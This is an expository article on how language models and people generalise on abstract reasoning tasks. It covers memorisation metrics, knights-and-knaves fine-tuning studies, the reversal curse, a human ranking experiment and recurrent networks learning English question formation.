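# How language models and people generalise differently on abstract reasoning problems

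## Learning by heart, and the many rules that fit the same examples

A language model is a computer program that continues text by computing how probable each possible next word is, given the words so far. Psychologists and computer scientists test these models on abstract reasoning problems, in which the solver sees a few examples, works out a rule and applies it to a new case. These problems include number series, analogies between strings of letters and puzzles on coloured grids. People can attempt the same problems, so their results can be compared with the models' results.

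*Memorisation* is storing particular training examples so that the learner can reproduce them, without a rule that covers new inputs. *Generalisation* is answering inputs that the learner never met in training, whether by a rule or by resemblance to stored examples. A model can get a new problem wrong for any of three reasons, which a test score does not distinguish. It may have only stored its examples, it may have inferred a rule that fits every example but is not the rule people infer, or it may have found the right rule and applied it badly.

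### Learning in the weights and learning from the prompt

Developers usually train a language model in three stages, as described in *SoK*, an overview of research on memorisation (Hartmann, Suri and colleagues, 2023). In pretraining, the model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, at each point in a huge collection of documents. After each batch of predictions, an automatic procedure adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the tokens that came next a little more probable. The second stage repeats this on a smaller set of prompts with suitable responses. In the third, people rate the model's answers, and the ratings are used to adjust the weights further. *Fine-tuning* is the general term for changing a trained model's weights by training it further on a smaller set of examples.

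*In-context learning* does not change the model's weights. A user writes a few examples into the prompt, followed by a new case, and the model infers the pattern from the prompt. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, liken fine-tuning to a closed-book exam and in-context learning to an open-book one. They used both methods, with the same example strings, to teach 18 openly available models artificial grammars, which produce meaningless strings of symbols. Fine-tuning mostly did better on new strings from the same grammar, but the two methods did equally well on strings from a different grammar.

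*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen and Chaudhry, 2025) reports that, with matched data, in-context learning could instead generalise more flexibly than finetuning, though not in every case. The studies used different materials, so their results need not conflict. They show that the choice of method matters, but give no reason to call either method better in general. Ghosh and colleagues found that the two methods led a model to assign similar probabilities to strings when it had half learnt a grammar, and that these probabilities became less similar as it learnt the grammar better.

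### One series, many rules

More than one rule fits the series 2, 4, 8. Doubling gives 16 as the next term. The formula n² − n + 2, where n is the term's position, also produces the first three terms (1 − 1 + 2 = 2, 4 − 2 + 2 = 4, 9 − 3 + 2 = 8), but gives 14 as the fourth. A learner that has only memorised the series can recite it but has no basis for predicting the fourth term.

The *intended rule* is the one the designer of a problem had in mind, usually the one most people infer. Here it is probably doubling. An *unintended rule*, such as n² − n + 2 here, is a different rule that also fits every example but may give another answer on new inputs.

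The numbers 2, 4, 8 fit both doubling and the formula n² − n + 2, and they give no reason to prefer either. Adding k(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3) to either rule, where k is any number, gives another rule that fits, because the added term is zero at the first three positions. At the fourth position it equals 6k, so a suitable k can make the fourth term any number. A fourth example of 16 would rule out n² − n + 2, but not n² − n + 2 + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/3, which also starts 2, 4, 8, 16 and continues with 30 where doubling gives 32. Including one more factor in the added term for each further example always gives another rule that fits, so examples can rule out hypotheses but can never narrow them to one.

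*Inductive bias* is whatever makes a learner prefer one rule over others that fit the same examples equally well. In a neural network, it comes partly from the architecture and the random starting values of the weights. Networks that fit their training sentences equally well can still extend a grammar differently. When a model learns from a prompt, its bias also includes whatever pretraining left in the weights. Some biases can be stated simply, such as the size principle, which favours the narrowest rule that covers the examples.

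Deliberately ambiguous examples can reveal a bias. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) tested which feature GPT-3 models used when two features of the example texts predicted the labels equally well. The models had a strong bias towards sentiment over shallow features such as punctuation. Adding an instruction could often change which feature they used, but strong biases were hard to overcome.

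### People's preference for simple rules

People have biases too. *How Can We Characterize Human Generalization and Distinguish It From Generalization in Machines?* (Thalmann and Schulz, 2025) reviews psychological evidence that they consistently prefer simple rules. People learn linear relations between two quantities faster than quadratic ones, and they tend to approximate a quadratic relation with a straight line. When they learn to sort objects into categories, they usually start with a simple rule and only slowly shift to comparing new objects with remembered ones. In one of the reviewed experiments, about a third of participants relied on a rule even though it plainly described the categories poorly.

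Another experiment trained people and rats to sort items in two ways. One followed a simple rule about a single dimension, and the other required weighing two dimensions together. After enough training, people and rats did equally well on both tasks. On items that neither had seen, the rats stayed at roughly the same level on both tasks, but people did substantially worse on the two-dimension task, which no simple rule captured.

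The intended rule in a puzzle is usually one that human habits make obvious, but those habits sometimes mislead people outside puzzles. When a language model's answer differs from the human one, it is wrong about what the puzzle-setter wanted, but the reasoning behind it may still be sound.

### Over-generalisation and under-generalisation

Chang and Bergen (2023) gave an early statement of this framing in *Language Model Behavior*, a survey of more than 250 studies, mostly of models up to the GPT-3 generation. They point out that a model can extend its training examples in infinitely many ways, and they interpret many known weaknesses as either under-generalisation, where a model applies a pattern to too few cases, or over-generalisation, where it applies one to too many. The extreme of under-generalisation is pure memorisation, where the model applies nothing from one example to any other.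 In a milder case, a model makes verbs agree with their subjects in common sentences but fails when the words are rarer or a clause separates subject and verb. The extreme of over-generalisation is producing the most frequent word whatever the context, a stage language models pass through early in training.

The two errors can occur together, because a model that fails to apply a specific rule often falls back on a crude one, such as choosing words related to those in the question. Chang and Bergen thought it more likely that models had memorised many arithmetic examples and generalised little, because performance depended on how often the numbers appeared in the training data and on the exact form of the input. They were judging models that are now several generations old. They also left open to what extent larger models learn better rules or just memorise more examples.

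A learner that answers 14 has a rule that covers exactly the same positions as doubling but gives different values. "Unintended rule" describes this better than either of Chang and Bergen's terms, which refer to applying a pattern too widely or too narrowly.

### Technical definitions of memorisation

Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that no clear line separates memorisation from generalisation. Researchers instead use working definitions, many of them written with privacy or copyright in mind. The most common one concerns verbatim reproduction. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) defines a string s as extractable with k tokens of context if the training data contain a passage p of k tokens followed directly by s, and the model produces exactly s when it is prompted with p and always chooses the most probable next token. For example, if the training data contain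 "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number counts as memorised.

This definition works well for phone numbers but badly for series that follow a simple rule. Suppose the training data contain the series 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, and a model prompted with the first half writes the second. By the definition it has memorised the series, but a model that had only learnt to double would write the same thing. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) call such cases reconstruction in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*. The model continues a predictable pattern, such as numbers that count upwards, and could do so for a sequence it had never seen. The smallest models they studied, with 70 million weights, were almost as good at this as the largest, with 12 billion.

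Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained a model, collected passages that it completed word for word, deleted those passages from the data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40 per cent of them. Some of these completions involved patterns or counting, but many of the passages still had near-duplicates in the data. When the researchers also removed passages that overlapped only in part, the share fell to about 1 per cent, so most of the 40 per cent was probably copied from near-duplicates.

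Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, propose a test that does not require retraining. They take the probability that a model assigns to a continuation after its own opening passage, and divide it by the average probability of the same continuation after other passages from the training data. A low ratio means that the continuation is common text, likely after many different passages. In the largest models of two older families, LLaMA and OPT, between 55 and 90 per cent of the sequences that the verbatim test would label memorised did not count as memorised under this stricter criterion.

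Verbatim tests can also miss what a model has stored. In an example from *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), GPT-2 continues "3.14159" with the first 25 digits of pi. When the prompt gives the opening digits of the constant e before those of pi, GPT-2 produces the first 824 digits of pi. The weights contained all these digits in both cases. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) notes that earlier work still largely tested opening passages in isolation.

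*Counterfactual memorisation* replaces the single test by a comparison. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define it for a training example x as a difference:

mem(x) = average performance on x of models trained with x − average performance on x of models trained without x

For each of three text collections, researchers trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of the documents, so that some models saw a given document and others didn't. A document's score was the average share of its tokens predicted correctly by models that had seen it, minus the average share for models that hadn't. A press announcement in capital letters scored 0.65. A stock-market notice with many near-copies on the web scored under 0.04, because models that hadn't seen it had learnt from the near-copies.

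The counterfactual score rightly excludes a doubling series, which any model can learn from many other pages. But if the training data contain thousands of copies of a software licence, the licence gets a low score even when the model can recite it in full. The score is also impractical for large commercial models, because nobody can train such a model hundreds of times. Tiwari and colleagues offer their ratio as a substitute that needs less computation. On 50 passages, its correlation with the counterfactual score was 0.71, which is good but far too low to treat the two as interchangeable.

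Findings about memorisation depend on how it is defined. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) applied three measures to the same training runs: a fixed threshold for how well the model predicts a string, the counterfactual comparison, and a stricter comparison with the best prediction that learning the language alone would allow. The measures led to contradictory conclusions about when the models memorised particular strings, and in what order. All these definitions concern text in the training data. The answer to a reasoning problem may not be in that data, and in that case the definitions cannot distinguish doubling from n² − n + 2.

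### Telling the explanations apart

The remedy is to choose an input for which the explanations predict different answers. Asking for the second term of the series doesn't help, because every explanation gives 4. The fourth term separates doubling from the quadratic formula, but not from a stored copy of a longer series, which also gives 16. Hartmann and colleagues observe that a correct answer does not reveal how the model arrived at it. Using an unfamiliar series, such as 37, 74, 148, makes a stored copy much less likely. Thalmann and Schulz recommend the same for tests on people, whose past experience is no easier to account for.

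Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) built an experiment on this principle in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights*. Each item has two features, the first either A or B and the second either X or W. Only the first feature determines the label. The network is given AX, AW and BW with their labels and is then tested on BX. A learner that has the rule gives BX the same label as BW. BX shares one feature with AX and one with BW, so a learner that judges by overall resemblance divides its answers evenly between their labels.

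Small networks that had learnt the items in their weights followed the rule completely, while those given the items only in the prompt generalised by resemblance. Language models were also given the items in the prompt. One with 70 billion weights fell between these two patterns, and one with a billion generalised almost purely by resemblance. The language models' items were words for colours and shapes, and a model might favour colour or shape regardless of the examples. The researchers therefore ran a control in which colour and shape predicted the label equally well, found a bias towards colour, and counted only departures from that baseline as evidence of a rule.

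With small networks, researchers can also calculate what each strategy would predict. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) compared a network's predictions with those of two memorising and two generalising predictors as the network learnt sequences from a limited number of random processes. For intermediate numbers of processes, the network could generalise for a time and then switch to memorising as training continued, so whether a network appears to memorise or generalise can depend on when researchers test it.

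When a problem is already familiar, researchers often use an *altered task*, a version changed so that a remembered answer or habit gives the wrong result. (Many papers call these counterfactual tasks, but they are unrelated to counterfactual memorisation.) Suppose the instructions require every number to be written with its digits reversed. The series 2, 4, 8 then continues with 61. A model that writes 16 may have followed habit or misunderstood the instruction. A *comprehension check* is a simple question that tests whether the solver understood the changed conditions, such as how to write twenty-five. If the model answers 52 but still continues the series with 16, misunderstanding is no longer a good explanation.

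Without such checks, a drop in the score is hard to interpret. In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) changed the inputs of eight code-writing models in small ways that a human reader would ignore, and recorded how sharply performance dropped. They accept that a sharp drop could mean either that the model had memorised the original or that it lacked the knowledge the changed version required.

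The wrong answers themselves carry more information. Ghosh and colleagues give the analogy of two non-native speakers who do equally well overall but whose different mistakes betray different habits of language. Reading the mistakes is also the way to detect an *execution error*, a wrong answer from a solver that has the intended rule but miscounts, misreads or misapplies it. An answer of 18 to the series looks like a slip in doubling, since neither of the two rules gives it. An answer of 14 is ambiguous, because a solver that was doubling might have miscalculated. Two more terms usually resolve it:

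| Explanation | Continuation of 2, 4, 8 |
|---|---|
| Intended rule (doubling) | 16, 32, 64 |
| Unintended rule (n² − n + 2) | 14, 22, 32 |
| Doubling with one slip at the fourth term | 14, 28, 56 |
| Only the series 2, 4, 8 stored | no basis for any term |

Slips of this kind tend to vary from one problem to the next, whereas an unintended rule produces the same wrong answer whenever the same situation comes up. This distinction is imperfect, because a solver can also misapply an unintended rule, and some slips are habitual. Researchers need a series of answers, preferably to several problems built in different ways, to see which explanation clearly fits best.

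## Logic puzzles and facts learnt in fine-tuning

Outsiders can rarely check whether a test problem was in a commercial model's pretraining data. Fine-tuning removes much of this doubt because the experimenters choose the training examples. They can then change one detail of an example and see whether the model's answer changes as it should.

### Knights and knaves

In a knights-and-knaves puzzle, everyone on an island is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. The solver works out who is which from what each person claims. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two people. Oliver claims that he is a knight and Jacob is a knave. Jacob claims that Oliver is a knight if and only if Jacob is a knight, in other words that they are both knights or both knaves.

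Suppose Oliver is a knave. If Jacob is a knight, the two are different kinds and Jacob's claim is false, but knights don't lie. If Jacob is a knave, they are the same kind and his claim is true, but knaves don't tell the truth. Both cases are contradictory, so Oliver must be a knight. His claim is therefore true, and Jacob is a knave. This is consistent, because Jacob's claim is then false.

If one word is changed, so that Oliver claims that he is a knight and Jacob is a knight, the same argument shows that Oliver is a knight, but now Jacob is one too. A model that has only stored the answer to the original puzzle will get Jacob wrong.

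Xie and colleagues wrote a program that generates such puzzles for two to eight people, solves them, and alters them slightly so that the solution changes. They fine-tuned two models, the openly available Llama3-8B and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, separately for each number of people. Each training set held 1,000 puzzles, except the two-person set, which held only 200 because few different two-person puzzles exist. One version of the training used only puzzles and answers, and another also included the reasoning steps.

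The puzzles were hard for most models of the time. Without fine-tuning, all but one of the models tested solved at most 70 per cent of the two-person puzzles and 11 per cent of the eight-person ones. The exception was OpenAI's o1, which solved 86 per cent of the eight-person puzzles. It is a *reasoning model*, meaning a language model trained to write out its working at length before it answers. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o-mini solved nearly all of its training puzzles.

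### A memorisation score

To find out how much of this success came from memorisation, Xie and colleagues combined two numbers:

memorisation score = accuracy × (1 − share of solved puzzles still solved after the change)

Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 training puzzles, and still solves 45 of those 90 after a small change. Its accuracy is 0.9 and the share it no longer solves is 0.5, so its score is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. This means the model solved 45 of the 100 puzzles only in their original form. A low score can mean that a model reasons well or that it solves almost nothing, so the score has to be read together with the accuracy.

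The fine-tuned models scored around 0.5 on the eight-person training puzzles. They scored higher on puzzles with more people, and GPT-4o-mini generally scored lower than Llama.

A positive score does not prove that a model has stored anything. A solver with no memory of any puzzle, which gets each one right half the time, would score 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Puzzles outside the training set provide the necessary comparison. With five and eight people, the models still solved a larger share of these puzzles after a change than of the training puzzles, which is good evidence that they had memorised some of the training set. With three people the two shares were similar, so the score is weaker evidence of memorisation.

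Changing the names or the order of statements lowered accuracy less than changing the logic did, so the models had not simply memorised the wording. But when the researchers swapped the roles, so that knights lie and knaves tell the truth, accuracy fell almost to zero and Llama's memorisation score rose to about 0.8. That high score is misleading, because the swap alters the task, and a model that had learnt to solve the original puzzles but still treated knights as truthful would fail in the same way. Xie and colleagues suspect a bias of this kind and base their main conclusions on the other changes.

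### Better at new puzzles too

Fine-tuning also helped with puzzles the models had never seen. Training on puzzles with one number of people generally improved accuracy on puzzles with other numbers. The clearest example is GPT-4o-mini, whose accuracy on new eight-person puzzles rose from about 1 per cent to 52 per cent after training on 10,000 other eight-person puzzles with answers but no reasoning steps. There are roughly 10²⁴ different eight-person puzzles of this type, so memorised answers cannot explain the gain.

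The memorisation score rose during training even as the models became more consistent. The formula allows both to rise. Suppose that early in training a model solves 30 of 100 puzzles, and still solves 6 of those 30 after they are changed. Later it solves 90, and still solves 45 of those after they are changed. Its score rises from 0.24 to 0.45 because there are more puzzles it can solve only in their original form, while the share of solved puzzles that it can still solve when they are changed rises from a fifth to a half.

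Another experiment trained the models on wrong answers, made by switching the roles of one or more people in each solution. Llama still improved on new puzzles, perhaps because most of the wrong solutions were right about some of the people. GPT-4o-mini, the stronger model, improved when at most half the answers were wrong, but when all of them were wrong it did not improve, and it got worse at easier puzzles. Only the results from Llama therefore support the claim that a model can learn to reason from entirely wrong answers.

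Xie and colleagues also looked for signs of reasoning inside Llama. They fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, to separate true from false statements about a puzzle. In the middle layers, the classifier separated them almost perfectly. It was tested on the same statements it had been fitted to, which makes high accuracy easier to reach. But it did less well on Llama before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning had changed something inside the model that was relevant to the puzzles.

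These results don't show that the models learnt the intended rule, which is to look for an assignment of roles that makes every claim consistent. Xie and colleagues say the models may have learnt shortcuts that work only for some puzzles. Such unintended rules could produce both the gains on new puzzles and the failures after small changes.

### Wrong answers stored on top of a working rule

Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, studied small networks in which memorisation and rule use are easier to separate. They trained a four-layer network from scratch on 40,000 sums of two four-digit numbers, and gave 5 per cent of the sums a random wrong answer. For instance, the training data might contain 3012 + 2473 = 7143. The correct answer is 5485, so the network can produce 7143 only by memorising it.

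The network first learnt to add. Partway through training it gave the correct answer to nearly all the corrupted sums, even though the training data contained only wrong answers to them. It then gradually switched to the wrong answers, while continuing to add new numbers almost perfectly.

Du and colleagues worked out which first digit the network would have given if it had stopped at an earlier layer. Just before the last layer, this was the correct digit for about half of the corrupted sums and the memorised wrong digit for about a tenth. In the last layer, the memorised digit replaced the correct one almost every time. The network was still doing at least part of the addition, then overriding the result.

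A second task used questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" The training data state that Drew is Adam's mentor and that Drew has a crush on Helen, so the solver has to find Drew first and then Helen. When the training data gave a wrong name as the answer, the network recalled that name partly through the steps it used for reasoning, although it could in principle have linked the name directly to the question. The researchers showed this by removing the traces of the mentor's identity from the network's internal activity. The network then became worse at producing the memorised wrong names, though the drop was smaller than for correct answers to new questions.

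In the addition network, this happened when units that had responded smoothly to whole ranges of sums began to respond differently to particular corrupted ones. Restoring the units' activity from earlier in training removed most of the memorised answers without impairing addition.

The network could therefore hold both memorised answers and the general rule, so a wrong answer from memory did not mean that the rule was missing. This result comes from very small networks with no pretraining and no written working, and Du and colleagues do not claim that learning always follows this order. Other small networks memorise sums before they learn to compute them.

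### When one network can do both

English past tenses show why a learner may need both a rule and memorised exceptions. The rule that turns "jump" into "jumped" would turn "go" into "goed", so a speaker has to memorise "went". *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) reduces this situation to a mathematical model.

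Each input x is a list of d random numbers, and each label is +1 or −1. With probability 1 − ε, the label follows a hidden rule, which is the sign of a weighted sum of the numbers in x. With probability ε, a coin toss decides the label, and the example counts as a "fact". The learner is not told which labels are facts. It has to reproduce the facts it was trained on and apply the rule to new inputs.

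A linear learner, which computes only a weighted sum, cannot both learn the rule and reproduce the facts well. If it finds the hidden weights exactly, it gets about half the facts wrong, because each fact is a coin toss that agrees with the rule only half the time. To reproduce more of the facts, it has to move its weights away from the hidden ones.

Learners with many more adjustable numbers can escape this trade-off. Farné and colleagues analyse *kernel methods*, which label a new input by its similarity to the training examples. The measure of similarity has a linear part, with strength μ₁, which captures the rule, and a nonlinear part, with strength μ⋆, which can store exceptions. For one standard method, kernel ridge regression, the best balance is

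μ⋆² / μ₁² = π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1

The ratio is about 0.94 if a tenth of the labels are facts and about 1.45 if a fifth are. More exceptions require a stronger nonlinear part. At the best balance, the learner reproduces every fact and has the lowest error on new inputs that this method can reach. In one case where a tenth of the labels were facts, the error was 20.8 per cent, compared with 20.1 per cent for the best possible learner of the rule.

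With four times as many examples, the error of kernel ridge regression eventually falls by about half, while the best possible learner's falls by about three quarters, so the relative gap between them grows. It is an open question whether any network can match the faster rate and still remember all the facts.

Farné and colleagues also tested the idea on photographs of cats and dogs, which had correct labels, and cars, which had random ones. In a four-layer network, the setting that best distinguished new cats from new dogs still gave every training car its random label. A two-layer network showed some trade-off between memorising the car labels and classifying new cats and dogs. So whether memorisation interferes with learning a rule depends on the learner's capacity and on how it represents its inputs. The theory does not cover language models, but it removes one common reason for treating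 evidence of memorisation as evidence against generalisation.

### The reversal curse

Anyone who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also say who the first woman in space was. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that language models trained on "A is B" often do not automatically learn "B is A".

They invented celebrities to make sure that the facts were new. Some training sentences put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and others put the description first. Each of 30 facts of either type appeared in 30 different wordings, always in the same order. Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on these sentences and then asked about the facts in both directions:

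| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% correct | 0.0% correct |
| Description, then name | 96.7% correct | 0.1% correct |

The questions were worded differently from the training sentences, so the model had learnt more than fixed strings. But when the question gave a description, the correct name was no more probable than a random name from the training data, so the model had apparently learnt nothing in the reverse direction. Larger models, more data and extra examples of other facts stated in both orders did not help.

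A test using questions about real celebrities and their parents gave a similar result but is harder to interpret. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but given the parent's name, it could identify the celebrity only 33 per cent of the time. For example, it named Tom Cruise's mother as Mary Lee Pfeiffer but failed to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often the training data stated these facts in each direction, and GPT-4 may also have been trained to avoid giving information about private individuals. Llama models without such training showed a similar gap.

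Part of the cause is what models are trained to predict. If a sentence gives a name and then a description, it trains a model that predicts the next word to produce the description after the name, but not to do the reverse. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, a model trained to fill gaps in a text. On one reversal task, GLM was right about 80 per cent of the time and Llama was never right. Changing the fine-tuning method raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 percentage points.

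Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on every text both forwards and backwards, keeping names and other chosen phrases in their normal order. This greatly improved performance on reversal tasks. They argue that collecting more ordinary text will not solve the reversal curse, because many facts are so rare that even the whole internet may state them in only one direction.

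### People and models learning the same ranking

Psychologists have long studied backward recall of learnt pairs, and people don't always do it well. A fair comparison therefore needs people and models to learn the same material. In *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't* (Cognitive Science Society, 2025), Han and McClelland taught both an invented ranking of five famous Americans by chess skill: Einstein, Presley, Lincoln, Roosevelt and Kennedy.

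Participants learnt only about neighbours in the ranking. They judged statements such as "Lincoln is better than Einstein" true or false and were then told the right answer. During training, the two names in a pair always came in the same order, but the test covered every pair in both orders. Some test statements therefore required a reversal ("Einstein is worse than Lincoln"), and others required combining several comparisons.

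Of the 72 people recruited, 54 learnt the training statements well enough to be included in the analysis. The researchers fine-tuned three openly available models with about 70 billion weights each, two from the Llama 3 family and one from DeepSeek. Half the rankings placed Einstein above Presley, as most people would expect, and the other half reversed the order.

| | People | Fine-tuned models |
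|---|---|---|
| Repetitions needed to pass 90% in training | 10 | 35 |
| Accuracy at the end of training | 97% | 100% |
| Test accuracy, Einstein above Presley | 90% | 79% |
| Test accuracy, Presley above Einstein | 86% | 73% |

The models were perfectly accurate on the training statements but did no better than guessing on reversed ones. People did well on all types of statement. The unexpected order of Einstein and Presley clearly lowered the models' accuracy. For people, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance.

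The human test scores come only from people who had learnt the training statements, so they overstate how well an average participant would do. But the models had learnt those statements even better than these people had, so poorer memory cannot explain the models' lower scores.

Han and McClelland think people did better because many of them worked out the whole ranking without being asked to. In a questionnaire, 37 of the 54 said they had relied heavily on an explicit ranking during the test. These 37 were faster than the others and about 10 percentage points more accurate. This is a correlation based on people's own reports, and good learners may have been more likely to form a ranking. Still, the response times fit the explanation. People without a ranking took longer over reversed statements and over those that skipped one or two places in the ranking, while people with one took about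 the same time over all the statements.

The models could use a ranking if they had one. Llama 3.1 answered almost perfectly when the prompt gave the correct order in a single line. When the prompt contained the original training statements instead, the models did better than after fine-tuning but worse than people. The expected order of Einstein and Presley still influenced their answers, even when they wrote out their reasoning. The study included no reasoning models, which might well have written out the ranking unprompted.

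### The same facts in the prompt

Lampinen and Chaudhry compared fine-tuning with learning from the prompt, mostly using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model scored close to zero on reversed questions after they fine-tuned it on Berglund and colleagues' statements about invented celebrities, but it answered nearly all the questions correctly when they put the whole training set in the prompt instead.

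The fine-tuned model's wrong answers help explain the difference. The training data also contained other celebrities, whose names sometimes came after their descriptions, and the model always chose one of those names, whatever description the question contained. It had learnt which names tend to end a sentence, an unintended rule that fits the training text well but doesn't help on the test. When the relevant sentence is in the prompt, the model has both halves available when it reads the question and can connect them in either direction.

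A model can learn reversed facts through fine-tuning if the training data state them explicitly. Lampinen and Chaudhry gave a model the training documents in a prompt, asked it to write down what followed from them, and added the results to the fine-tuning data. A model fine-tuned on the enlarged set did about as well on the celebrity reversals as one with the facts in its prompt, and better on several other tests. Similarly, Han and McClelland's more successful participants worked out the ranking during learning instead of waiting for the test.

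Putting the facts in the prompt had a smaller advantage for comparisons between nonsense words, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". The advantage was also smaller when the facts belonged to a large system of categories, where ordinary fine-tuning did better than chance on reversals. Lampinen and Chaudhry suggest that related facts can help the model to answer. For example, a model that has learnt that birds include eagles may also have learnt that eagles have wings, which helps it to connect eagles with birds. When the training data gave only the larger category something belonged to, and the questions were about what followed from that, putting the facts in the prompt helped very little.

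By contrast, models mostly learnt the artificial grammars of Ghosh and colleagues better through fine-tuning than from the prompt. Fine-tuned models of different sizes and families also reached similar levels, while results from the prompt varied widely between models, even within one family. A reversed fact follows from a single sentence, which the model can consult if it is in the prompt, but the model has to infer a grammar from many strings, and repeatedly adjusting the weights is probably better suited to that.

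## Turning statements into questions: two grammars that fit the same sentences

English speakers turn "The man is happy" into "Is the man happy?" by moving "is" to the front. This fits both a *linear rule*, which moves the first "is" in the sentence, and a *hierarchical rule*, which moves the "is" of the main clause. Both rules give the same question when a sentence contains only one "is", so a learner that has seen only such sentences must rely on its inductive bias to choose between them.

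The two rules turn "The man who is tall is happy" into different questions. A learner using the linear rule moves the first "is" to the front, which gives "Is the man who tall is happy?" No English speaker would ask this. A learner using the hierarchical rule first groups the words. "Who is tall" is a relative clause describing the man, so "the man who is tall" is the subject and the second "is" belongs to the main clause. Moving that "is" to the front gives "Is the man who is tall happy?"

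A relative clause makes the two rules produce different questions only if it comes before the main verb. "The man is greeting a boy who is tall" also contains "is" twice, but the first one belongs to the main clause, so both rules give "Is the man greeting a boy who is tall?" Experimenters can therefore train a learner on quite long sentences without revealing which rule is correct.

### The poverty of the stimulus

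The linguist Noam Chomsky built a famous argument on such facts. *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2020) summarises it. Children rarely hear questions like "Is the man who is tall happy?", and most of what they do hear fits both rules, yet everyone who learns English acquires the hierarchical rule. Chomsky concluded that people are born with a bias towards rules based on the hierarchy of phrases. Linguists call this the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, where the stimulus is the language a child hears.

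Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama tested the second claim in 1987. They had children aged three to five ask a doll questions, using prompts such as "Ask Jabba if the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy". The children made many mistakes, but none asked "Is the boy who watching Mickey Mouse is happy?", as the linear rule requires. This is good evidence that children of that age do not follow the linear rule. The experiment cannot show whether they were born with a bias against the rule or had already learnt from other sentences that English is hierarchical.

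The main reply to Chomsky is that other sentences give children evidence of hierarchical structure. In "my walrus by the yaks does read", "does" agrees with "walrus", although "yaks" is closer. Phrases such as "by the yaks" also appear in several places in a sentence, and a grammar with phrases can describe them once and reuse the description. A child who generally prefers simple explanations might conclude that the whole language is hierarchical and treat questions the same way. McCoy and colleagues point out that this assumes the child will apply one kind of rule across different parts of the language. Other critics of Chomsky say that children do hear questions that settle the matter.

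### Recurrent networks trained on ambiguous questions

McCoy and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on sentences about zebras, newts and yaks, generated by a simple grammar with 75 words. A marker at the end of each sentence indicated whether the network should copy it or turn it into a question. All the training questions fitted both rules. The training data included sentences with a relative clause on the subject, but only in the copying task.

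The test used sentences with two different auxiliaries, the small verbs that move to the front to form a question. "Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle" becomes "Do your zebras that don't dance chuckle?" under the hierarchical rule and "Don't your zebras that dance do chuckle?" under the linear one. Most networks rarely wrote the whole question without an error, such as confusing two similar words. McCoy and colleagues therefore scored only the first word, which is enough to tell the rules apart and excludes most of these errors.

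These were recurrent networks, which read one word at a time and update a list of numbers, the hidden state, after each word. The researchers compared a simple update design with two more elaborate ones, GRU and LSTM. Some of the networks also had *attention*, which lets a network use its earlier hidden states while it writes. Attention can select those states by position or content. The table gives the share of test sentences for which the first word followed the hierarchical rule, as the median of 100 training runs.

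| Design | No attention | Attention by position | Attention by content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | failed on ordinary sentences | 43% | 64% |
| GRU | 1% | 78% | 17% |
| LSTM | 2% | 5% | 1% |

These designs have no obvious connection with grammar, yet they led to different rules. Switching from attention by position to attention by content moved the simple network towards the hierarchical rule and the GRU away from it. Part of the gap between the GRU and the LSTM comes from a limit on the hidden state. A GRU keeps the numbers in its hidden state between −1 and 1, while part of an LSTM's state can grow without limit, which makes it easier to count words and so to track which auxiliary came first. Limiting the LSTM in the same way raised its hierarchical share with attention by position from 5 to 43 per cent. Removing the limit from the GRU lowered its share from 78 to 54 per cent.

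The results also depended on chance. Runs of the same network differed only in the random starting weights and the order of the training sentences, yet the hierarchical share for the simple network with attention by content ranged from 17 to 90 per cent. A single run would therefore have been a poor guide to that design's bias.

### Building the hierarchy in

McCoy and colleagues also built tree-shaped networks, which combined words into phrases and phrases into larger phrases according to each sentence's correct structure. When both the reading and writing halves were built this way, the network followed the hierarchical rule in 99 per cent of cases. A tree-shaped network given the wrong trees followed it in only 5 per cent. Adding brackets around the correct phrases in the text raised an ordinary GRU's score from 1 to only 35 per cent.

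A second task tested whether any network favoured hierarchical rules in general. The networks had to put sentences such as "my zebra by the yaks swam" into the present tense. The correct form is "swims", because the verb agrees with its subject, but a linear rule that makes it agree with the most recent noun gives "swim". Every ordinary recurrent network almost always followed the linear rule, including those that had mostly followed the hierarchical rule for questions. The tree-shaped network chose the correct form 94 per cent of the time. It could also learn the linear rule of moving the first auxiliary when the training sentences required it.

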